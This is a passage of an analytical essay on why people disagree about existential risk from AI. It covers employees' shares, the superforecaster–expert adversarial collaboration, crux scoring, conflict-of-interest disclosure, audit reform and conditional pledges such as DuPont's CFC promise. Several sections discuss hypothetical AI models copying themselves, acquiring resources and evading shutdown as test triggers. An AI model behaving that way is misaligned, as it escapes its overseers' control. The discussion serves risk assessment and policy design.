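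This is good evidence that he means what he says. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which makes his incentives slightly harder to judge. If his warnings lead to the slowdown he wants, those shares will probably lose value, which makes his stand more costly. If talk of danger works as advertising, they may gain. His resignation post also drew more than 115 million views, and that attention is a reward too, although he could hardly have counted on so much of it.

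His departure is weaker evidence of how large the danger is. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to later, so he wasn't revealing a hidden test result. His departure is even weaker evidence about his former colleagues, because among thousands of employees, a few will resign on principle whether the rest are sincere, self-deceived or cynical.

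The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice, and explained it publicly when he joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. In 2022, before he had this stake, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He acknowledged that shares create a conflict of interest. When people who influence a company's trade-offs between safety and sales own part of it, choosing safety costs them money, and dropping out of the race could cost them a great deal. He thought the shares could bias how an employee reads a safety evaluation, or that the employee could read it correctly and still put shareholders' interests above the world's.

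Carlsmith decided to take the shares for now and give them up if his role or the situation changed. In the meantime he would keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. He gave weight to the money he could donate and to security, freedom and his family. He also warned that if only safety staff were asked to refuse shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and fewer strong researchers would choose safety work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, but a new employee can't introduce that policy alone.

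One critic objected that a person who evaluates a model's character should first make sure he won't lose a fortune if he finds further training unsafe. The critic doubted that good intentions would be enough. People can measure AI risk so poorly that they will rarely see clearly that human survival depends on a particular decision, and even honourable people rationalise when the stakes are that unclear. The commission experiments support the critic here, since the advisers who knew from the start what they would earn gave the more biased advice.

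Another Anthropic employee replied that their shares hardly affect their judgment. They had pledged half of the shares to charity and had never noticed them influencing an argument about company policy. They thought that friends, colleagues and even the choice to live in San Francisco or Berkeley distort people's views far more, which fits Kahan's remark that economic interest explains little about who believes what. But not noticing a bias is weak evidence against it, since the agents in the company-sale experiment greatly underestimated theirs. A pledge to charity doesn't remove the stake either, because the donor still wants the charity to receive as much as possible.

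Keeping shares can make an employee's warning more persuasive to colleagues. If she tells them that a launch should wait, and that the delay will cost her as much as it costs them, she is harder to dismiss than someone with nothing to lose. Outsiders may find her less credible for holding shares, because many of them think predictions of extinction are good for business.

### The charge against people who warn

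In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has founded several AI companies, argues that people also have incentives to exaggerate AI risk. He says that companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including competitors that release their models openly, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to excite investors. He adds that frightening claims attract attention easily and let people present themselves as saviours, as when a company promises that its AI will be safe, unlike its rivals', or a legislator promises a law to prevent extinction. New rules also create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply, and Ng alleges that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law, had this kind of conflict of interest.

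He also says he has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. He says some of them then keep going because they want to be consistent with their earlier statements.

Most items on Ng's list are reasons to say AI is dangerous whether or not one believes it, so they support the promotion reading. But the praise and the wish for consistency could change what a person sincerely believes, and they would influence campaigners and professors as much as chief executives. They would also influence sceptics, who are praised by their own side. Sun says "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, so a young engineer there may win more approval by mocking the danger than by warning about it.

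Critics also say that organisations working on AI safety depend on fear for their funding. They often mention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. They argue that if those leaders announced that the risk was small, donors would leave and staff would struggle to use their specialised experience elsewhere. Defenders reply that the staff could earn as much or more in the technology industry, and that donors might welcome a more moderate MIRI.

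Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, says that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He also says that he has changed the organisation's mission twice. Around 2001 he told his main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards advanced AI, that making it safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he declared that technical work wouldn't solve that problem in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. The 2001 change shows some independence, because he was raising a problem with the work his funder was paying for. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so neither shows what would happen if he announced that the danger was small.

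A co-founder of Mechanize, a company that ultimately wants to automate all valuable work, similarly defends himself by saying that he was publicly sceptical about AI risk from at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Like Yudkowsky and Amodei, he can point to beliefs that came before most of the money. In all three cases, the belief more likely led to the job than the other way round. Each could still have become more certain afterwards than the evidence justified, since each has built a career on being right.

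Critics can find a motive for almost anyone. They can say that Huang denies the danger because he sells chips, that Amodei stresses it because a slowdown would protect his company's lead, and that Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown because he wants to catch up. If Amodei had called AI harmless, the same critics would have said he was protecting his shares. Suppose a critic can find a motive for 95% of people whose judgment is biased and 90% of people whose judgment isn't. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a speaker is biased by 95/90, which raises a 50% probability to about 51%. If the critic can do this equally well for optimists and pessimists, finding a motive is no evidence of which side is closer to the truth.

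Some facts could still be evidence of bias because they are much more common among biased people, such as an estimate that changed after a person acquired shares, or a test that someone trusted until it produced an unwelcome result. The public cases include very few such facts. Ng himself concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he usually argues about a policy's effects and leaves aside its supporters' motives.

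## Tests of whether shared evidence brings opponents closer

Researchers can't find out what Huang or Amodei would believe if they had no stake in AI, but they can bring less famous opponents together, give them the same material and see whether their estimates of AI risk move. If people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence or have never heard the other side's best arguments, their estimates should end up closer together.

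### Eight weeks of structured argument

The most thorough test so far was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design and carry out a study together. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on near-term questions. Neither group persuaded the other much during the tournament, and critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for alarm.

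Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and described the work in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a later version in the December 2025 issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

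Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. For the project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years.

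The sceptics' median estimate of that outcome by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

The arguments achieved even less than that suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments or the public had begun to respond to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown now seemed more feasible. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

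Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups listed much the same points for the sceptics, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. The sceptics could likewise list the concerned group's main arguments. But participants could list an argument without appreciating why others found it persuasive, and some still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

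The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being, would occur in the next thousand years. The groups disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

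Small shifts in belief are common when scholars in other fields collaborate with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked researchers who had done this whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

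A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. The researchers then calculated the risk of catastrophe that each person's estimates implied if the event didn't happen.

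They scored each question in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to reduce her own uncertainty. For an event with probability p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the score is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))].

Someone who puts the risk at 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which is about as much as the concerned group expected to learn from its highest-ranked questions.

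The value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it using the pair of participants with the median score, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

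| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael thought 31.5%. The researchers combine the two by averaging the odds geometrically, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

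0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

one point less than the gap they started with. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% or about 1.2 points, apparently because their score uses logarithms. If the testers do find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before. They come closer in expectation only because the other outcome is more likely, and it would reassure Yael.

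The reduction is small because nobody can consistently expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Yael's two conditional estimates, weighted by the 31.5% probability she gave the crux, average back to her initial 22.9%, and Blake's average back to 0.20% in the same way. If both had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would have equaled the initial gap. Evidence can be expected to bring two such people closer only to the extent that they disagree about what the evidence will be.

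The report gives an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think it would be 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice thinks the chance of such growth is 1% and Bob thinks it is 44%. By 2030 one of them will have been surprised, and they will agree almost completely. The project found no crux like this. Its participants disagreed less about what would happen before 2030 than about what those events would mean for 2100.

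A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't expect to move far. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%. The 5% applies to one question at a time. Participants didn't say how they would respond if several surprising things happened at once, so the questions together might close more of the gap.

These forecasts could later serve as a test for motivated reasoning. Biased updating on AI is hard to measure because nobody agrees how much a given result should count, but here each participant has said so in advance. The median sceptic put the risk at 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities and 0.1% if they did not, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. If testers announce such a finding and a sceptic who gave those figures still says 0.1%, she will have departed from her own standard. So will a concerned participant who said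 he would be less worried if nothing had turned up by 2030, and then isn't. Neither case would prove motivated reasoning, because people learn other things in the meantime, or the event may happen in a milder form than they imagined. One sceptic had already objected that models might pass the test "only barely".

### Waiting for one's peers to move

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%. The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to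 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

The question about alignment researchers was also the most likely to push the groups apart. In the median pair, the concerned participant put the risk at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried. The sceptic, whose risk estimate was practically zero, put that chance at 1% and wouldn't change their estimate either way. The combined forecasts imply that the researchers will probably stay worried, which would raise the concerned participant's estimate to about 34% and widen the gap.

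Following one's peers can be reasonable. If people whose judgment we trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something we haven't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation, but they acknowledge that people may also simply defer to their group, as identity-protective cognition would predict. An experiment could help separate the two. Suppose a superforecaster learns that most of her peers have raised their estimates in a secret ballot, while the group's public position hasn't changed. The news is as informative as an open announcement would be, but agreeing with it in public could still hurt her standing. If she changes her estimate much less than she would after an open announcement, loyalty is probably part of the reason.

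Either way, if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's views will stay the same until someone changes their mind for another reason.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much beliefs about AI depend on explicit arguments, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on "potentially non-epistemic factors". It refers readers to research on motivated cognition, including Kunda's. The project can't show whether stakes influenced the forecasts, because it didn't measure them and wasn't designed to compare people who gain from AI with people who don't. The organisers chose the sceptics for their low estimates and well-argued forecasts, and the concerned group included people whose careers are in AI safety. If stakes did matter, they may have mattered as much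 for the concerned group as for the sceptics. The result does suggest that opponents' odds can stay hundreds of times apart even when neither side is made up of AI company shareholders.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

No second round of forecasts from the same 22 people seems to have appeared, and most of their questions won't resolve until 2030. The 2022 tournament that the sceptics came from is a partial substitute, because some of its questions have now resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 near-term questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

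The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

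This counts against the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, which was a large part of their case. But several of these questions measured how fast language models improved, so the errors on them are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones. The benchmarks also measured general abilities such as mathematics. The sceptics had indicated in 2023 that such progress would hardly affect their view of the danger, unlike a finding that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. A sceptic could therefore admit a ten-year error about mathematics and keep almost the same p(doom). The published scores also describe the whole tournament, so they don't show how accurate the 11 sceptics were.

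### Where an argument divides and why people hold its premises

While adversarial collaboration requires opponents who agree to take part, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for points of disagreement in what people had already said in public. The study first circulated in 2025 and was revised in September 2026. It used episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives, from 2018 to March 2026.

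They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five types. A factual premise concerns what is true now, such as how well current models reason. A forecast concerns what will be true, such as whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. A causal premise links a cause to an effect, such as the claim that AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs. A definitional premise gives the meaning of a term, and an evaluative premise concerns what is good or bad. The models also added unstated premises that the guests' conclusions depended on.

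The researchers had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same guest, and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
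|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Almost two-thirds of the guests' root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. Current facts took up more of their arguments than anything else, but only half as large a share of their root disagreements. A small share of the root disagreements were about definitions.

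LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there may be no second chance.

The 7,526 pairs aren't independent observations, because they reuse fewer than 200 conclusions from guests on a single podcast. The margins of error account for this, and the excess of causal and forecasting disagreements remains. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The method also seems able to detect disagreements about values. When guests discussed AI companions, evaluative disagreements were more common than their share of the premises would predict, although that sample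 was too small to rule out chance.

Theories based on cultural values also predict disagreement about facts and forecasts, so Koçak and colleagues go too far when they argue that such theories would not have predicted this pattern. Kunda found that people need reasons a dispassionate observer would accept, which implies that a motive will usually appear in an argument as a causal claim or a forecast. An official who has staked her career on a national AI programme, for example, defends it by arguing that AI will be controllable, not by saying that she needs it to continue. Kahan's nanotechnology subjects were divided by their values, and they too disagreed about whether benefits would outweigh risks.

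Knowing where two sides disagree doesn't explain why each side holds its premise. Opponents in the dispute over AI would differ mostly over causes and forecasts whether values drove the whole dispute or played no part in it. The finding that they differ this way therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds that values are at work.

The researchers anticipate the objection that speakers leave their values unsaid. They reply that their method recovers unstated values and that the adversarial collaboration also found few moral disputes. Both replies concern values as missing steps in an argument, and don't address whether values are the reason someone finds a forecast convincing. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

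Knowing where the two sides disagree is still useful because it shows what evidence would be relevant. A test of whether AI assistants can block manipulation bears on LeCun's argument, unlike a debate about the worth of human life. Whether LeCun or Yampolskiy would accept an unwelcome result depends on why they hold their premises, which we can't learn from a transcript.

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave reassuring answers on when AI will far surpass humans, whether it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond, although these questions have little to do with each other. This pattern would appear even without a common cause such as temperament or motive, because the organisers picked people with extreme overall estimates, and someone with a very low overall estimate will usually have low figures for most of its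 parts.

### Identical data and different answers

Analysts who disagree about policy can reach different results from the same data. In 2026, the economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau reported on an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed immigration.

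The difference came largely from modeling choices, such as which countries and years to include. Other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction. This is some evidence against the idea that each team honestly used the best method it knew.

However, Borjas and Breznau couldn't assign anyone's politics at random, and few of the researchers opposed immigration. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau published with the participants in 2022, found that researchers' beliefs explained little of the wide spread in results. The two findings are compatible because politics can shift the average answer while most of the variation comes from other choices.

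Analysts with the same data may therefore still disagree if they can choose how to use it. Limiting that choice may help. In a variant of his experiment with AI agents, Yang stated more precisely which effect the agents should estimate and pointed out which variables were recorded after the exposure. The label's influence on their conclusions shrank but didn't disappear. Rival AI companies or governments could likewise agree on how to score a safety test before anyone sees the results. They would then have less room to disagree about the outcome, but could still disagree about what it implies for p(doom).

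### Telling people what experts think

Most people never see the data and rely on what experts say about it. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of telling people how much climate scientists agree. In their online experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

The message improved people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. Their beliefs about climate change moved much less, by 0.06 to 0.10. At 0.10, the average person who read the message would hold a stronger belief than about 54% of those who didn't. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. People who trusted climate scientists less, or were more right-leaning, moved more than others, mostly because they had underestimated the consensus to begin with.

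That last result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of identity-protective cognition, according to which people whose group rejects a claim should resist it most. But AI researchers have no comparable consensus to report. Their estimates of the risk run from 0% to 100%, so an accurate message would let readers choose whichever expert they like.

People who knew little about the subject also changed their views most at the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares's paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after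 the event.

The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates, two lowered them and none raised them. Familiar and unfamiliar attendees had begun with similar estimates, so their estimates were further apart after the event.

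Ten experts are too few to tell us much about experts in general. Among the 32 attendees who had heard "a great deal" about the subject, 22% raised their estimates. If experts were equally likely to raise theirs, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Attendees rated their own expertise, and only after the event. Newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

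Soares also had a stake in the result, because he was measuring the effect of his own talk and his organisation exists to persuade people that the danger is great. The paper does report the result least flattering to him, that none of the experts became more worried. More importantly, most of the audience was already alarmed and heard one main speaker, so the event wasn't a meeting of opponents. The study shows that a persuasive hour-long talk can change newcomers' views, but it shows very little about whether evidence brings people with settled views closer together.

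### Estimates since the events of 2026

AI systems became much more capable in 2026, and several serious incidents drew public attention. If shared evidence brings people together, the range of risk estimates might have narrowed, but nobody can yet say whether it did. Checking this requires surveys that repeat the same question before and after the events, and AI Impacts, which runs the main series, held its latest round in December 2024. Each round also had different respondents, and the rise in the median between the last two doesn't mean that people agree more. Pollsters in 2026 put different questions to different people, and only once. Respondents to the Harvard survey answered twice, but on the same evening, so their answers can't show change over the year.

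Whether researchers find that opponents have moved closer in a future survey could also depend on how they measure the gap. Suppose a sceptic's estimate rises from 1% to 5% and a pessimist's from 20% to 30%. The gap grows from 19 to 25 percentage points. But the ratio of the pessimist's odds to the sceptic's falls from about 25 to about 8, so by that measure they are much closer.

In 2023, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that two AI incidents with large and rising death tolls by 2030 would raise their estimate of the risk to 1.3%. The new estimate would be thirteen times the old one, but still far below the concerned group's 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute could now put the original question to the same 22 people and compare their new estimates with the ones they said they would give after such events.

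## Ways to decide without first agreeing on the risk

After eight weeks of argument, the concerned group's odds of an AI catastrophe were still about 210 times the sceptics'. Companies and governments may have to decide what to do about AI while their estimates of the risk are that far apart. Two sides that disagree about the danger can still agree on who will check a claim, or on what each will do if a particular event occurs.

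### Declaring an interest

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it, as Carlsmith did when he wrote about his Anthropic shares. Listeners who know about a stake can, in principle, correct for it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that declaring a conflict can make matters worse. Their subjects estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

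Suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden interest says it holds $21, and the estimator subtracts $1 out of habit and guesses $20. An adviser who has revealed his interest says $25, and the estimator, now warned, subtracts $3 and guesses $22. Her error has doubled from $2 to $4, even though she is more suspicious.

Cain and his co-authors give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel morally licensed to act on it, and they also inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. Their *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms in further studies. Clients may also feel more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, even when they trust it less.

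Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used coin jars, but with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They too conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Some other experiments found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that it helped because the set-ups made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. An executive who sincerely holds a lower estimate of AI risk because she owns shares isn't lying, so listeners have no such clue.

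The coin-jar estimators knew which way their adviser's interest pointed, but people disagree about this with AI forecasts. Listeners who all know about Amodei's shares could correct his 25% in opposite directions, because some think the shares have lowered his estimate and others think he raised it as promotion.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives instead of disclosing them. Since 1996, a court had required factories there with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards that seemed sensible. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

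Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for soot and other airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with only about a fifth of the true readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably never took them.

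The two-year trial covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

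Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. These false reports fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely rose.

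The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The reform didn't end misreporting, since auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit.

Most of these auditors were probably cheating knowingly, which is different from motivated reasoning. Repeat measurements catch both, because an engineer can find that the first reading was wrong without knowing why. But this method only works for things that can be measured, so a second team could use it to check whether a model evades shutdown in a test, but not to check an estimate of p(doom).

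### Agreements that bind only if something happens

Tests of that kind can also determine when a promise takes effect. Suppose a worried official asks an AI company to stop training larger models for a year. The chief executive, a sceptic, would lose 50 by stopping, in whatever units he counts, so he refuses. She then asks him to promise to stop only if testers find that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown.

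He gives that event a 2% chance, so he expects the pledge to cost him

0.02 × 50 = 1.

She gives it a 30% chance and thinks a pause would be worth 50 to her, so the pledge is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 to her. If she offers a concession that is worth more than 1 to him and loses her less than 15, both are better off by their own estimates. For example, she might drop a licensing rule that would leave him 5 worse off now. This bargain exists only because they disagree about the danger. If he also put the chance at 30%, he would expect to lose 15 from the pledge, exactly what she expects to gain.

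Motivated reasoning makes the executive more likely to sign. If his hopes have lowered his estimate from 10% to 2%, the pledge seems to cost him 1 instead of 5. If he claims to believe the 2% figure but turns down 5 in exchange for signing, he is acting as though the chance were above 10%. He may have another reason to refuse, such as fear of a false alarm, but others can ask him what it is.

Real opponents may be closer together on the trigger than this. Blake and Yael, the median pair in the adversarial collaboration, put the chance of such a finding at 15% and 31.5%. If keeping the pledge would cost Blake 50, its expected cost to him would be 7.5. If a pause were worth 50 to Yael, she would value the pledge at about 16, which still leaves room for a deal. But Blake would need something substantial in return, because he thought the risk would be hardly any higher even after a positive finding.

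The motive to misjudge returns when the tests are done. When the executive signs, he expects to lose 1. If testers later report that a model copied itself in three attempts out of 20, after a tester had corrected one of its mistakes, he will lose the full 50 by admitting that the event has occurred. He will look hard for flaws in the test, and his engineers will probably find some. Solution aversion adds to this motive, since the remedy is now a year without new models.

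If the company judges whether the trigger has been met, and would acknowledge a real trigger only one time in five, the pledge is worth 3 to the official instead of 15. If the official judges instead, and would declare the trigger met half the time whatever the tests showed, the pledge would leave the executive 25 worse off and he wouldn't sign. Both need a judge who gains nothing from either answer.

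A neutral tester is hard to find in AI, because testers also have careers and convictions. The Gujarat rules suggest a way to approximate one. Both sides could approve a list of testers, draw one at random, pay from a common fund and have a second team repeat part of the work. They would also have to write down beforehand how many successes would be enough and how much help a model may receive.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

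DuPont made a promise of this type in 1975. The year before, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it named no outside judge of the evidence.

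For years DuPont said the evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer was too weak. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986, while researchers were still arguing about the cause, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

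Three American senators then asked DuPont to keep its promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman replied that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont's last step looks like a response to science, because the treaty was already signed and the company's prospects for substitutes can't have changed much in 20 days. Its turn in 1986 is harder to explain as a response to science. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that regulation suited DuPont commercially. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the profits were modest. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them unless a law removed the cheaper product.

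Both probably mattered. Substitutes made it affordable for DuPont to accept the evidence, and the evidence of March 1988 determined when it committed to a full phase-out. It is unclear whether its managers had sincerely doubted the science before then, because they would have asked for more research whether they believed the warnings or had talked themselves out of believing them.

For 13 years, DuPont had decided for itself whether its trigger had been met. The Montreal Protocol gave the job of assessing the evidence to international expert panels, which had to report at least every four years. In 1990, governments used the panels' findings to turn the planned halving of CFCs into a full phase-out. Industry engineers, who had both a stake in the outcome and useful knowledge, sat on the panels that assessed substitutes but couldn't decide alone.

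An AI company would find it harder to follow DuPont's example. It can't give up its most advanced models as easily as a firm can give up 2% of its revenue, and it has no safe substitute to sell to the same customers.

### Pledges and evaluators in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

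Anthropic had written the trigger, would have judged whether it had occurred, and could cancel the pledge at any time. Such a company has most reason to cancel just when the event becomes likely, so the official in the example should have given very little in return for the promise. Anthropic may still have made the change in good faith, because a company that stops alone takes all the losses from stopping and may not reduce the danger if its rivals carry on. A pledge that takes effect only when competitors accept the same terms would avoid this problem. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, under which it came into force only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined.

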